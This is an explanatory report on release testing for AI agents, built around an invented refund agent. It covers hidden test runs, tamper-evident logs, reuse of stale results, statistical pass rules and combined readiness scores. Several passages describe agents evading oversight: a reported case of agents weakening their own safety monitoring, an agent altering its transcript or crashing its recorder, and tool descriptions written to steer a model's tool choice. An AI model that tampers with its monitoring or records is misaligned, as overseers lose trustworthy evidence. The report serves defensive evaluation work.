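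Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish every score, including those of private variants. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) still allows companies to test several variants and receive the scores privately, but Arena marks a score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released model. This is a sensible way to remove the luck, because the new votes played no part in choosing the variant. The shop could do the same by choosing a version and then testing it once on unused tasks. A reader would still need to know that the shop did this only once.

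### How to reveal missing runs

One remedy is to register the planned runs in advance. Before the final test, the shop would write down the version, the tasks, the scoring rule, the number of runs and the pass mark, and enter the plan's digest in a public log. For each outside test, *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) recorded digests of its system, data and scoring program before producing any output, then ran the test once. The paper discloses that the first test's matching rule later proved too lenient, and it no longer counts that test's results as evidence.

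The plan's date needs independent support. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) gives, to the second, the time its authors froze their plan, but acknowledges that only their private repository records it. A reader can check that a copy of the plan is unchanged, but can't confirm that the plan came before the results. Keita and Homan point out that even a reliably dated plan doesn't tie the reported numbers to a particular run. The shop could register a plan for one run, then repeat that run until it passed.

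Numbering every run makes some omissions visible. If the bundle contains runs 1 to 6 and run 8, the reviewer can ask about run 7. K-Veritas, a tool from Keita and Homan, reports each run to a separate signing service when the run ends, even if it failed or someone interrupted it. The signed report gives the number of runs made and the number kept. The tool is in early use, and its public registry held 43 records in October 2026. It would reveal the discarded runs if a team used it for all twenty, but not if the team made nineteen of them without it. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for recording what agents do, has the same weakness because its numbering reveals gaps only in traffic that passes through the recorder.

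Another remedy is for a separate party to keep a log. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that signatures can't replace such a log when the question is whether an agent recorded all its actions. The same argument applies to test runs. Suppose one team makes a single run and signs it, while another makes twenty and signs only the best, which is identical to the first team's run. Both teams hand over the same files, so nobody can tell from them which team left runs out. More signatures don't help, because the second team's signature on its chosen run is as valid as the first team's signature on its only run.

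If an outside log records more than one run, the claim that the evaluation was run only once is false. Confirming the claim is harder, because the reader has to know that no run could have bypassed the log.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how well outside logs reveal altered records. They made a harness omit or invent model output in 28 runs, and the harness's own hash chain still passed every check. They also kept a separate log of what passed between the harness, the model and the test machine. Comparing this log with the harness's records, using detection rules fixed in advance, revealed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. The researchers made the alterations themselves, so someone who knew the rules might evade detection more often.

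Ordinary software can leave things out of its records as well. The unmodified SWE-agent harness omitted some of the model's tool calls in 19 of 28 runs. When it rejected a reply, it recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

Example Lab bills the refund shop for every call to Model X, so the shop already has a rough outside log. Twenty runs of 500 conversations would add 10,000 conversations to the bill, and a reviewer who found only 500 in the bundle could ask about the rest. The extra calls may be innocent, since developers probably use the same account. A team trying to hide runs could open a second account, and even a specialist logging company sees only the traffic that reaches it. For an agent that can pay out at most 50 euros at a time,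 a dated plan and a check of the bill may still be enough.

### When the agent can reach the log

The tested agent may be able to alter the log. None of the refund agent's three tools edits files, but a coding agent often works on the machine that stores its transcript. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened their own safety monitoring. The recorder must therefore run where the agent cannot alter it.

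The design in *Agentic process evidence* keeps the stored logs and the signing key away from any tool the agent can call. Protecting the key is as important as protecting the logs, because an agent with the key could sign a false transcript. K-Veritas also records actions of chosen types before they take effect, so the agent can't act first and then prevent the recording. An agent that can't edit the log might still be able to crash the recorder, so the shop should never count a run without a log as a pass.

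## When old results still hold for a new version

A protected log and a valid signature can establish what happened when the invented shop tested version 1.4. A month later, the shop wants to release version 1.5 and has to decide which of the old results it can keep. The only change is to the refund tool's description, the text given to the model to explain what the tool does and when to use it. The description used to read "Issues a refund for an order", and a developer has added "Use this whenever a customer is entitled to one".

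Some tests never involve the description, so rerunning every test would be safe but wasteful. Keeping every old result would take no work, but some might no longer hold. *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (Mukhopadhyay and Nalla, 2026) sets out conditions under which a stored result can replace a new one, and measures how often real projects reuse results that no longer apply.

### Six conditions for reusing a result

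For each control *k*, the policy sets a contract with three terms. *D*(*k*) lists the declared dependencies, meaning the files and settings that can affect the control's result. *τ*(*k*) is the longest a result can stay usable, and *S*(*k*) is the set of keys whose signatures count. The candidate has a context *χ* (its intended use, setting and risk tier) and a digest *v*(*d*) for each part *d*. A stored record *q* is usable at time *t* only if it meets all six conditions below.

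| Condition | In symbols | Version 1.4's fraud result, used for 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| An authorised party signed the record | The signature on *q* verifies under a key in *S*(*k*) | Met, if the policy authorises the shop's test server |
| The control's contract is the same | Contract digest in *q* = digest of *k*'s current contract | Met |
| The context is the same | Context digest in *q* = digest of *χ* | Met (English web chat, refunds up to 50 euros) |
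| The declared dependencies are the same | Dependencies in *q* = *D*(*k*), and digest of *d* in *q* = *v*(*d*) for every *d* in *D*(*k*) | Not met, because the tool description differs |
| The record is in date | *t* ≤ *t*(test) + *τ*(*k*) | Met (one month old, with a limit of six) |
| The candidate passed | Status of *q* = pass | Met |

Evidence that meets all six is admissible. (Mukhopadhyay and Nalla call such a record "valid" and use "admissible" for the whole candidate, which must also name the policy now in force and have a valid record for every control that its risk tier requires.)

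The fraud result fails the fourth condition, so the shop has to run the 300 fraud attempts again. It also has to rerun the 500 ordinary tasks because version 1.4 missed the pass mark, and it would have to do so even if nothing had changed. The shop may have released version 1.4 under an exception, but a failed result still counts as a fail when an exception is granted. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), which proposes a method for evaluating deployed AI systems, has the same rule.

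Some results can still hold for a new version. Suppose the shop has a third control, LIMIT-01, which sends requests for more than 50 euros to the refund tool's code and checks that the code rejects them. The model plays no part in this test, so its result still holds after a change to the tool's description if the description and the code have separate digests. If the shop keeps both in one file, changing the description changes the file's digest, and the shop reruns LIMIT-01 unnecessarily.

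The second condition has a gap. As Mukhopadhyay and Nalla define it, the contract covers dependencies, age and signers but not the pass mark. A fraud rate of 1.5%, marked "pass" under policy 2.0, would therefore still meet all six conditions under policy 2.1, which halved the limit to 1%. The shop could add the pass mark to the contract, but it would then have to rerun the test whenever the mark changed. Storing the measurement and having the gate compare it with the current mark would avoid those reruns. Lupo, Nguyen and colleagues built software that works this way (*Continuous Assurance of Agentic Security Auditors for Software Delivery Decision Gates*, 2026). When they applied a stricter policy to results already on file, the verdict changed from "pass with exceptions" to "fail" in about a millisecond, with no new test.

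### Is one sentence worth 300 conversations?

There is some evidence that a single sentence in a tool's description can change how often a model uses the tool, which supports rerunning the shop's whole test set after such a change. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, gave models two identical tools and added to one description a sentence that called the tool the most effective one and told the model to use it whenever possible. GPT-4.1 and a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, used that tool more than seven times as often as the other. The size of the effect doesn't carry over to the refund agent, because it has only one refund tool and the models tested are now old. But the developer's new sentence also tells the model to use a tool more, and that tool pays out money.

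Rewriting a tool's description to improve it can also make an agent perform worse. *AT-AT* (Ravichandran, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of improving tools automatically on a customer-service benchmark, with 30 attempts per task to separate real changes from chance. Its own method, which edits both descriptions and code, raised the agent's completion rate on telecom tasks by 7.25 percentage points. An adaptation of an earlier method, DRAFT, which rewrites only the descriptions, lowered that rate significantly, so the shop should rerun the fraud test.

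### When reuse and a full rerun give the same decision

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla call two approaches decision-equivalent if they always lead to the same release decision. They argue that reusing valid records and rerunning the other controls is equivalent to rerunning every mandatory control, under four assumptions:

1. The declarations are complete. If *D*\*(*k*) is everything that can change control *k*'s decision, then *D*\*(*k*) ⊆ *D*(*k*).
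2. Every declared dependency has a digest, or the policy has an explicit rule for treating two versions of it as equal.
3. Each control's decision follows with certainty from its declared inputs, or both approaches apply the same statistical rule.
4. The gate enforces the conditions for admissible evidence.

A control without a valid record runs under either approach. If a control has a valid record, its declared inputs haven't changed since the test. By the first assumption, nothing else can affect the decision, and by the third, the same inputs lead to the same decision. The gate therefore receives the same passes and fails under either approach.

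The refund agent doesn't fully meet two of these assumptions. The shop has no digest for Model X, and the agent can handle the same customer differently on different days. Ordinary software mostly meets both assumptions, but the first causes problems there too.

### Keeping the planner away from the gate

In Mukhopadhyay and Nalla's design, a program called the planner picks which controls to run after a change. It selects every mandatory control that depends on a changed part, lacks a valid record, or has been triggered by an event in live use. If no control's declarations include a changed part, the planner runs every control.

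The gate, which releases or holds the candidate, works out the mandatory controls from the policy and checks each record itself, without reading the planner's output. Suppose a bug makes the shop's planner treat tool descriptions as documentation, so it skips the fraud test. A gate that checked only whether every scheduled test had passed would release version 1.5. The separate gate holds the release because the fraud record has the old description's digest. The planner's mistakes can therefore cause unnecessary tests or delays, but they can't make the gate release a candidate without a valid record.

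Mukhopadhyay and Nalla tested their gate against two weaker ones that they consider common in practice. The planner-trusting gate releases a candidate when every scheduled control has passed. The signature-only gate requires a signed pass for each mandatory control and checks that the candidate names the current policy, but not who signed, when, or for which version. All three gates released two legitimate changes and held a candidate that had honestly failed a test. They differed on nine faults and manipulations:

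| What went wrong | Planner-trusting | Signature-only | Full gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planner skipped a test that a data change had made necessary | Released | Released | Held |
| The evidence came from a different deployment | Released | Released | Held |
| Someone edited a failing result after signing | Released | Held | Held |
| The model team signed its own result | Released | Released | Held |
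| The evidence was too old | Held | Released | Held |
| The policy changed before release | Released | Held | Held |
| A team submitted a tier-3 system as tier 1 | Released | Released | Held |
| Nobody ran a mandatory test | Released | Held | Held |
| A dependency was missing from the declarations | Released | Released | Released |
| **Held** | **1 of 9** | **3 of 9** | **8 of 9** |

The people who built the full gate also chose the nine cases, so these scores aren't detection rates. The table is more useful for showing which check stops which fault. For instance, the full gate caught the false risk tier because it makes risk classification a mandatory control, with a record tied to the system's context.

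In the last case, someone changed the team's definition of the groups of people that a fairness test depended on. The test's declarations didn't mention the definition, so every digest on the list still matched. The refund shop could make the same mistake by leaving the returns policy pages off the fraud test's list. If someone then edited a page to say that regular customers need no proof of purchase, the agent might become much easier to cheat, but the old result of zero out of 300 would still meet all six conditions. Better cryptography wouldn't help, because the gate can compare a record only with *D*(*k*), the list somebody wrote, and not with *D*\*(*k*), the things the result really depends on.

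### Stale results in 714 public pipelines

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla measured how often this happens in projects that use Data Version Control (DVC), a tool for machine-learning pipelines. Each DVC project has a file that lists its stages, such as preparing data, training a model and evaluating it, and the declared dependencies of each stage. DVC reruns a stage only if its definition, a declared dependency or a declared setting changes, or if an earlier stage that feeds it must rerun. Each stage can therefore stand in for a control, with its output as the evidence.

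The researchers started with 3,524 candidate projects and kept 714, which had 38,083 commits (saved changes) in total. For each commit, they worked out which stages DVC's rule would rerun. They then analysed the code to find what each stage actually used, including any code files it imported. A result was stale if the rule would have reused it even though one of these inputs had changed.

The rule avoided 83.4% of stage executions, but it reused at least one stale result in 3.3% of commits. Those commits came from 218 of the 714 pipelines (31%), some of which had the problem often.

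Evaluation stages, which are the closest match to release tests, were the most exposed. Of their reused results, 4.9% were stale, compared with 2.8% for training and 2.0% for data preparation. (The researchers sorted stages by name and command, so some of the labels may be wrong.)

Incomplete declarations were the norm. Of the stages that imported code from elsewhere in the project, 74% left at least one of those files off the list. This usually did no harm because the missing file rarely changed on its own, which probably explains why so few people noticed. Software can find most of the missing files by following the import statements, and the replay tested several rules that do so or take other precautions:

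| Rule for rerunning stages | Executions avoided | Commits with stale code or settings | Commits with stale results, counting software packages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared dependencies only | 83.4% | 3.3% | 13.2% |
| Declared dependencies and imported code | 81.6% | 0.4% | 10.5% |
| The same, and rerun Python stages when package lists change | 73.8% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Rerun everything after an undeclared change | 45.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

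Adding imported code is clearly worthwhile because it removes most of the stale reuse and reduces the savings by less than two points. The last column is harder to interpret because an updated package might affect every stage or none, and the code analysis can't determine which.

#### How many of the stale results were wrong?

A stale result can still be correct. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla examined 40 randomly chosen cases by hand and found a real undeclared dependency in 36. In 14 of those, the change had plausibly altered the result, as when one project rewrote the system prompt of the AI agents it was benchmarking. In the other 22, the change was harmless, such as a new function that the stage didn't use. If the sample is representative, about 1.2% of all commits reused a result that was probably out of date in substance.

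The Cook County Assessor's Office in Illinois publishes one of the pipelines, which produces initial values for homes in the county. In January 2024 a developer corrected one line of the evaluation script. The old line lowered every estimate above 1 to 1 before calculating certain statistics on how uniform and fair the valuations were, and the new line raised every estimate below 1 to 1. The project hadn't declared the script as a dependency, so DVC would have kept the old statistics. The replay found stale reuse in 83 of the 264 commits before August 2024, when the maintainers added the scripts to the declarations, and in none of the 141 commits after that. The drop to zero is little evidence that the analysis is accurate, because the analysis looks for undeclared files and had fewer to find. But the maintainers' decision to declare the scripts suggests that the gap was real. The paper doesn't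 show that the office ever relied on an outdated statistic.

The most direct check is to rerun the stale stages and compare the outputs. The researchers tried this with 40 cases, but only three gave a usable comparison. The output changed in one, a pipeline that predicts which customers will leave, after someone added 13 features to an undeclared settings file. It stayed the same in the other two. In a fourth case, the stage no longer ran after the change. Four more cases gave different outputs in two runs of the same version, and the rest failed for reasons such as missing files or packages. Three comparisons are too few to estimate how often stale results are wrong, so the researchers based that estimate on their own reading of the 40 audited cases.

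The replay also relies on public DVC projects, many of which are coursework or personal experiments, and on commits, which aren't releases. A company might declare its dependencies more or less carefully. The code analysis misses some stale reuse because it can't detect files whose names the program computes at run time, or data stored elsewhere. Most of these pipelines train and test conventional models rather than agents. Following import statements would find the refund agent's control code, but not a change to Model X or to a tool description that the agent downloads from another company's server.

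### Spot checks

The shop can look for undeclared dependencies by rerunning a random share of the controls it planned to reuse. If it reruns a fraction *ρ* of them at each release, and a missing dependency affects a control in *n* releases, the chance of never catching it is (1 − *ρ*)ⁿ. With *ρ* = 0.1 and *n* = 10, that chance is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. To get it below 5% within ten releases, the shop would need to rerun about 26% of the reused controls each time.

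These figures are optimistic because they assume a spot check always exposes the fault. In the audit, only 35% of the stale cases involved a change that plausibly altered the output. If the same rate applied to the shop, the chance of missing the fault through ten releases would be (1 − 0.1 × 0.35)¹⁰, or about 70%.

The replay also compared ways to respond when a spot check finds a missing dependency. With 10% of reused stages rerun, adding only that dependency to the list reduced the number of commits with stale reuse by at most 22%, because new files kept introducing new omissions. Switching the whole project to automatic declarations after the first discovery reduced it by up to 55%, and using automatic declarations from the start reduced it by 87%. Spot checks are therefore better for checking whether the lists are reliable than for repairing them one entry at a time.

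### The same agent, a different result

Agents often give different outputs when run twice, even at a temperature of 0, whereas a DVC stage that cleans a table will usually give the same one. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at a set of programming tasks and found that the score from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on which run they picked. Results on individual tasks can also change while the overall score stays similar. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of web development agents, 113 of 980 tasks changed between pass and fail across two runs with the same coding model at temperature 0.

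Randomness weakens the claim of decision equivalence. The third assumption allows for it if both approaches use the same statistical rule, but the same rule can give different results on different samples. Suppose the fraud control allows no successes in 300 attempts and the agent's true fraud rate is 0.2%, below the 1% limit. The agent passes with probability 0.998³⁰⁰, or about 55%. If the shop has a pass on file and reruns the test with nothing changed, the agent will fail about 45% of the time.

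That doesn't invalidate the stored pass, but reusing it means that a weak agent that passed by chance keeps its pass until something forces a new test. The shop could rerun the test more often, but it would then have to keep the failures too, or it would be choosing the best of twenty runs again.

### Models that change unseen

The fourth condition can't catch a change to Model X if Example Lab keeps the same name. In the trial by Lupo and colleagues, switching from one named OpenAI model to another made the software reject the old evidence and report "inconclusive" until someone supplied new results. The software responded correctly, but it can do so only when the change is visible.

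Outsiders can detect some hidden changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) uses the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next words, which some services return with the answer. These can reveal a single step of further training, a much smaller change than a few test questions would be likely to expose. But only 23% of the reachable services on OpenRouter, a gateway to hundreds of models, returned the probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) treats the problem as a statistical test that an ordinary user can run, balancing false alarms against missed changes and cost. An alarm from either method shows that the model has changed but not whether the refund agent has become worse, so the shop would rerun the tests that depend on the model.

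### Choosing an expiry date

An expiry date limits the damage from undetected changes. It adds little for LIMIT-01, whose dependencies all have digests, but a lot for the fraud test. Suppose, for illustration, that Example Lab makes an average of two unannounced changes a year, at random times. The chance that none has happened since the test is about 85% after one month and 37% after six. On those assumptions, the shop's six-month limit is too long for the fraud test, although it may be fine for the code test. Each control should therefore have its own expiry date instead of sharing one for the whole release.

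There is little evidence on how long the periods should be. Srivastava suggests that approvals last at most 90 to 365 days, depending on the possible harm and the strength of the safeguards, but labels these figures as illustrations. Srivastava's rule that an approval can't outlast the evidence it depends on is useful whatever the numbers are. If the fraud result expires after a month, the approval does too, unless someone repeats the test.

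Test results need more than an expiry date, so the format in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) combines a validity period with a machine-readable list of events that end it early, such as new access, the removal of a critical control, or a model change that could alter the tested behaviour. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) uses "evidence decay" for what happens when an agent's surroundings change, for example when its memory fills with outdated assumptions. An agent can become unreliable in this way without failing a release test.

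Expired evidence should stay on file. Version 1.4 resisted 300 fraud attempts in June, and that will still be true when the result is of little use for judging the current agent. *AgentEval* (Gao, 2026) keeps the original judgment unchanged and separately checks whether people may still rely on it. Gao altered copies of stored evidence in 48 ways, for instance by changing which test specification a result pointed to. Checking only the files' digests missed 36 of these faults, because each file was intact and only the connection between files was wrong.

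### Selective re-evaluation

Selective re-evaluation means repeating only the tests that a change could affect. *Operationalising Multi-Dimensional Evaluation for Conversational Agents* (Kumar M, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) uses the term more narrowly, for regenerating only those scores that came back incomplete or malformed. The six conditions allow two outcomes, reuse or rerun. Srivastava proposes four: no effect, human review, retest, and invalid. The outcome depends on how critical the changed part is to the evidence and on whether the change is a patch, minor or major. Evidence with a "retest" outcome can support the existing approval until a deadline, but not a new approval.

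If the refund tool's description is critical to the fraud result, a patch calls for a review and a minor change calls for a retest. The shop would have to decide whether adding a single sentence is a patch or a minor change. Even if each of twenty patches gets a quick review, together they could produce a very different agent. Srivastava acknowledges that the scheme doesn't handle this and advises setting a limit on accumulated changes. Nobody has tested whether the scheme leads to better decisions.

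*From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) is stricter. It allows reuse only if the declarations are complete and no dependency has changed, and it assigns a separate status, "unknown", when nobody can tell. Model X would often have that status, so the shop would have to rerun every test involving the model at every release. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) takes a middle position. The shop could keep its task definitions and scoring rules after an update, but claims about what the agent does would need new evidence if the tested version had changed materially. This approach seems the most sensible of the three for a rented model, provided the evidence also expires quickly.

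The shop could also run only part of a test. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) divides a test set into groups of similar cases, runs a few cases from each group on the new version, and uses the agent's logs to rank the groups by how likely they are to have got worse. On software repair tasks, this found the affected groups sooner than a random order did. The trial covered changes to prompts and models, not tools. For the refund agent, such a ranking could show early that late-parcel tasks had gone wrong, so the shop could skip the other tests. The shop couldn't claim a pass for the full set, because it would have run only part of it.

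### A statistical rule in place of exact equality

Digests can still show that the agent's files are the same, but they can't be used to compare its behaviour, because two transcripts will almost never match word for word. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) replaces the exact comparison with a confidence interval for the agent's success rate and three possible verdicts. The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above the pass mark and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive. With a pass mark of 85%, an agent that succeeds in 90% of its attempts is inconclusive after 50 or 100 attempts but passes after 200.

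Comparing two versions is harder, because there are two rules that sound alike. One releases the new version unless the test shows that it is worse. The other releases it only if the test shows that it isn't worse by more than a set tolerance, which statisticians call non-inferiority. If *d* is the new score minus the old one, *s* is the standard error of that difference, *ε* is the tolerance and *z* is about 1.64 for 95% confidence, the rules are:

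No detected harm: *d* + *zs* ≥ −*ε*

Non-inferiority: *d* − *zs* ≥ −*ε*

Suppose the shop will accept a drop of two points on ordinary tasks. Version 1.4 scored 94% on 500 tasks, and version 1.5 scored 92% on another 500. The difference is −2 points with a standard error of about 1.6, so *d* + *zs* is about +0.7 and *d* − *zs* is about −4.7. The shop would release version 1.5 under the first rule but hold it under the second. The first rule also gets easier to pass as the test gets smaller, because a smaller test has a larger standard error, which raises *d* + *zs*.

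Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, simulated both rules for a model scored separately on 32 groups of tasks. Its performance on one group had fallen by slightly more than the tolerance. The first rule released the model in 99.7% of trials and the second in 2.6%. With such a small excess, many of those releases would have done little harm, but the first rule offers almost no protection against a fall of this size.

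The safer rule needs a lot of data. If both versions of the refund agent had scored 94% on 500 tasks each, *d* − *zs* would be about −2.5, and version 1.5 would still fail with a two-point tolerance. To have an 80% chance of passing when the versions are truly equal, the shop would need about 1,750 tasks per version. Zhang, Wu and Qian ran only one experiment on real data, on recognising handwritten digits, and its tests were too small for any update to be approved.

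The shop can reduce the cost with a sequential test, checking the evidence after every attempt and stopping as soon as it is strong enough to pass or fail the agent. In Bhardwaj's example with a 90% pass mark, a fixed test needs about 109 attempts. A sequential test needs 52 on average if the agent meets the mark and 34 if its true pass rate has fallen to 80%. The money saved depends on the agent. Bhardwaj estimates that complex runs cost $5 to $15 each, so checking 50 scenarios with 100 attempts each would cost $25,000 or more, but the paper's own 7,605 trials cost $227 in total.

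When a test can't show that the new version is good enough, Zhang, Wu and Qian keep the old one. They can do this safely because they have the old model's exact files. The shop has all its own files for version 1.4, but it can go back to the agent it tested in June only if Example Lab still serves the same Model X.

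## How evidence becomes a release decision

In June, the invented shop had to decide whether to release version 1.4. Even if every passing record in its bundle was admissible, meaning that it concerned this exact candidate and was still valid, the evidence could still be too weak. A test with three fraud attempts is as admissible as one with 300, but three conversations are too few to justify letting an agent pay out money.

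Admissible evidence is sufficient if it is strong enough for the decision. That depends on the stakes as well as the test. If the refund tool's limit were 5,000 euros instead of 50, the same 300 conversations would be much weaker grounds for a release.

*From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* uses "sufficient" more narrowly, for evidence that covers every property a claim requires and comes from a source able to establish it. A code test can't show that someone with authority approved the release, and a language model's review can't show that the reviewer was independent of the team. Passing some tests also doesn't make up for failing another. If the shop ran two fraud tests and the agent failed one, the claim that it resists fraud would stay unsupported. The design also checks the approval again just before deployment, in case the files or the policy have changed since someone signed.

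Companies can turn the evidence into a decision in three main ways.

| Design | What decides | Likely outcome for the invented version 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate pass marks | Every control has to reach its own mark | Hold, because 94% on ordinary tasks misses the 95% mark |
| Combined score with blocking conditions | One number, plus a list of faults that rule out release | Release with caveats, if the score is high enough and nothing blocks it |
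| Human judgement on a written case | A named person who has read the arguments for and against | Depends on why the 30 tasks failed and what the failures would cost |

### Separate pass marks

*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) sets a threshold for each of five quality measures. The gate promotes a version that meets all five and holds one that narrowly falls short so that engineers can review it. It rolls back a version that falls below a lower, critical threshold on any measure, for example 70% of the original threshold.

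The refund shop should not set the critical line at 70% of the pass mark for everything. On ordinary tasks, where the mark is 95%, this puts the line at 66.5%, which seems reasonable. But a fraud limit of 1% means the agent must resist 99% of fraud attempts, and 70% of that is about 69%. The gate would then only hold an agent that gave in to 30% of fraud attempts, when it should reject that agent.

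When a test is too small to show whether the agent meets the required standard, Bhardwaj's gate sends the result to a person instead of blocking the release. It does the same when the tests have covered too little of the agent.

Some evidence suggests that separate scores catch different problems. *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (Maiorano, 2026) describes about three months of testing on a working chat agent. One set of tests used known questions, and another used simulated customers with a goal, such as finding the best option and then applying it. The agent passed 97% of the known questions on average, but only 41% to 70% of the simulated customers' scenarios, depending on the run. In one run of all the tests together, the quality scores from different layers were almost uncorrelated (between −0.15 and 0.14), though a single run is thin evidence for the exact figures. Good answers to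 known questions were therefore a poor guide to whether customers would get what they came for.

The main drawback of separate marks is that a good agent can easily miss one by chance. If an agent has a 95% chance of passing each of 20 independent controls, it will pass all 20 only about 36% of the time. A list of passes and fails also doesn't show whether version 1.5 is better overall than version 1.4, which is one reason people want a combined score.

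### The ProofAgent Index

Bousetouane's ProofAgent Index combines four scores, each from 0 to 100. Evaluation (*E*) covers how the agent behaved in tests. Context (*Q*) covers the quality of its instructions, documents, tool descriptions and guardrails. Compliance (*C*) covers the evidence that it meets the applicable rules, and governance (*G*) covers matters such as ownership, approval, monitoring and rollback. With equal weights, the raw score is their geometric mean:

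raw score = (*E* × *Q* × *C* × *G*)^(1/4)

Suppose the refund agent scores 40 on governance and 90, 85 and 80 on the other three measures. The geometric mean, which is the fourth root of the product of the scores, is about 70.3, compared with an ordinary average of 73.75. The gap grows as the governance score falls. In Bousetouane's experiments, an agent needs 65 to be "ready with caveats" and 85 to be "ready". With the other three scores unchanged, the ordinary average would drop below 65 only if governance fell below 5, while the geometric mean would do so if governance fell below about 29.

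The geometric mean still lets strong scores make up for part of a weak one, so the index adds blocking conditions. These include a prohibited use, a critical safety failure, a breach in tool use, missing compliance evidence that the policy requires, and an unresolved governance finding. If any of them applies, the final score can't exceed 64, one point below the review mark:

final score = min(raw score, 64)

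If the refund agent had an unresolved governance finding, its overall score would fall from 70.3 to 64 and the gate would block it. The overall score would stay at 64 even if all four component scores rose to 95. The harness also reports the raw score so the team can see whether a blocked agent is improving.

#### How well does the index predict failures?

Bousetouane, who works at ProofAgent.ai, the firm behind the tool, tested the index on 12 configurations. These combined two fields (healthcare and finance), three language models of rising capability, and two setups. One setup had weak instructions, limited guardrails and no complete governance profile, while the other had fuller instructions, guardrails and governance details. For each configuration, the evidence for the index came from 25 turns of conversation, and another 10 turns with different traps served as a held-out test.

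Eight configurations failed the exam and four passed, giving 32 possible pairs of one passing and one failing configuration. The passing configuration had the higher index score in 31 pairs and tied in the other. Counting the tie as half gives an AUC of 0.98.

The result is less impressive than it sounds. All six blocked configurations already scored below 64, so the cap didn't change their scores, yet the paper reports an AUC of 0.97 without it and 0.98 with it. The paper also reports an AUC of only 0.80 for the evaluation score alone, but in its results table every failing configuration has an evaluation score of about 52 or less and every passing one has at least 96, which gives an AUC of 1. On those figures, adding the context, compliance and governance scores made the prediction slightly worse. The exam also came from the same harness as the index, so it can't show how well the index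 predicts failures with real customers.

A larger trial of 10,000 turns found defects in 65.7% of turns under the weak setup and 17.8% under the fuller one. This is decent evidence that an agent's setup matters. But the fuller setup changed the instructions, tools, guardrails and governance evidence together, so the effect of the governance evidence can't be separated from the rest. The weakest model still failed in 52.1% of turns with the fuller setup, which suggests that good documents can't make up for a poor model.

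### Should a company combine the scores at all?

A combined score lets a manager compare versions and see a trend without studying dozens of separate results, and it is easy to report to the board. However, a high total can hide a serious defect.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* proves this for any weighted arithmetic average. For example, if four measures have equal weights and one is critical, an agent that scores 100% on the other three and zero on the critical one averages 75%. It outranks an agent that scores 70% on all four. A geometric mean would give the first agent zero, but it can still misrank agents in less extreme cases. The refund agent's scores of 90, 85, 80 and 40 have a geometric mean of 70.3, which narrowly beats an agent with 70 on all four.

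The weights are also hard to justify. If the shop counted governance twice, the refund agent's score would drop from 70.3 to about 62.8, below the mark of 65, even though the evidence hadn't changed. *EmbodiedGovBench* (2026), a benchmark for the governance of robots and similar agents, has 22 adjustable weights and acknowledges that they haven't been calibrated against data. It defends equal weights as a neutral default, publishes the separate scores too, and recommends checking whether the ranking changes under at least three sets of weights. That check takes little work, and any company with a combined score should do it.

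People also change their behaviour once a score becomes a target. *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (2026), a review of indices that governments use, warns that people can raise a fully compensating score by improving only what is easiest to improve. A geometric mean reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Raising the refund agent's governance score from 40 to 60 would lift its index to 77.8, while perfect behaviour in every test would lift it only to 72.2. Rewarding work on the weakest area is sensible if the governance really improves, but a busy team may find it easier to write documents than to make the agent behave better.

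Supporters of combined scores can argue that blocking conditions deal with the worst cases. *AgentAudit* (2026) combines ten scores but caps the total at 30 if security, tool faithfulness or execution integrity scores 29.9 or less. This protects against a complete failure in one of those areas, but the total can change abruptly at the threshold. If security had a weight of 15%, an agent with 30 for security and 90 for everything else would get 81, while the same agent with 29.9 for security would get 30.

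Both sides could accept using the blocks and separate scores to decide whether an agent may be released, and the combined score to rank the versions that qualify. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* recommends this, and it is consistent with Bousetouane's other specification, EIO-Agents, which doesn't let a score threshold decide a release. Used this way, the combined score does little harm, provided the separate scores are shown on the same page.

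### Missing evidence in the AGO Quality Gate

All these designs need a rule for results that don't exist. Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues (2026), in *AGO AI Quality Gate*, describe a gate for systems that look up documents before answering. They work at Protom Group, the consulting firm that uses it for clients. The gate distinguishes four types of evidence, which at the refund shop might look like this:

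- observed: the harness recorded 300 fraud attempts
- declared: Example Lab states that it has not changed Model X
- inferred: the shop concludes from steady scores that Model X is probably the same
- missing: nobody tested whether the agent hands out store credit improperly

The gate can promote a version, send it to a person for review, block it, or mark it "not evaluable". Missing evidence should lead to review or "not evaluable", never to promotion. Otherwise a team could improve its results by deleting the bad ones. Suppose a compliance check has ten items, of which the shop meets six, fails one and has no evidence on three. Leaving out the unknowns gives 6 out of 7, or 86%, while counting them as unmet gives 6 out of 10, or 60%. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), which proposes an index for rating AI producers, recommends the second method for safety-critical use, along with minimum scores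 for each area.

AGO doesn't score a gap as zero either. It records the gap and its likely impact, which works only if a check that never ran leaves a record. Under Zeloni and colleagues' formula, the gate promotes a case if it has at least one result and no failures, so a check that vanished without an error message would go unnoticed. The shop should give the gate a list of required checks to compare with the results.

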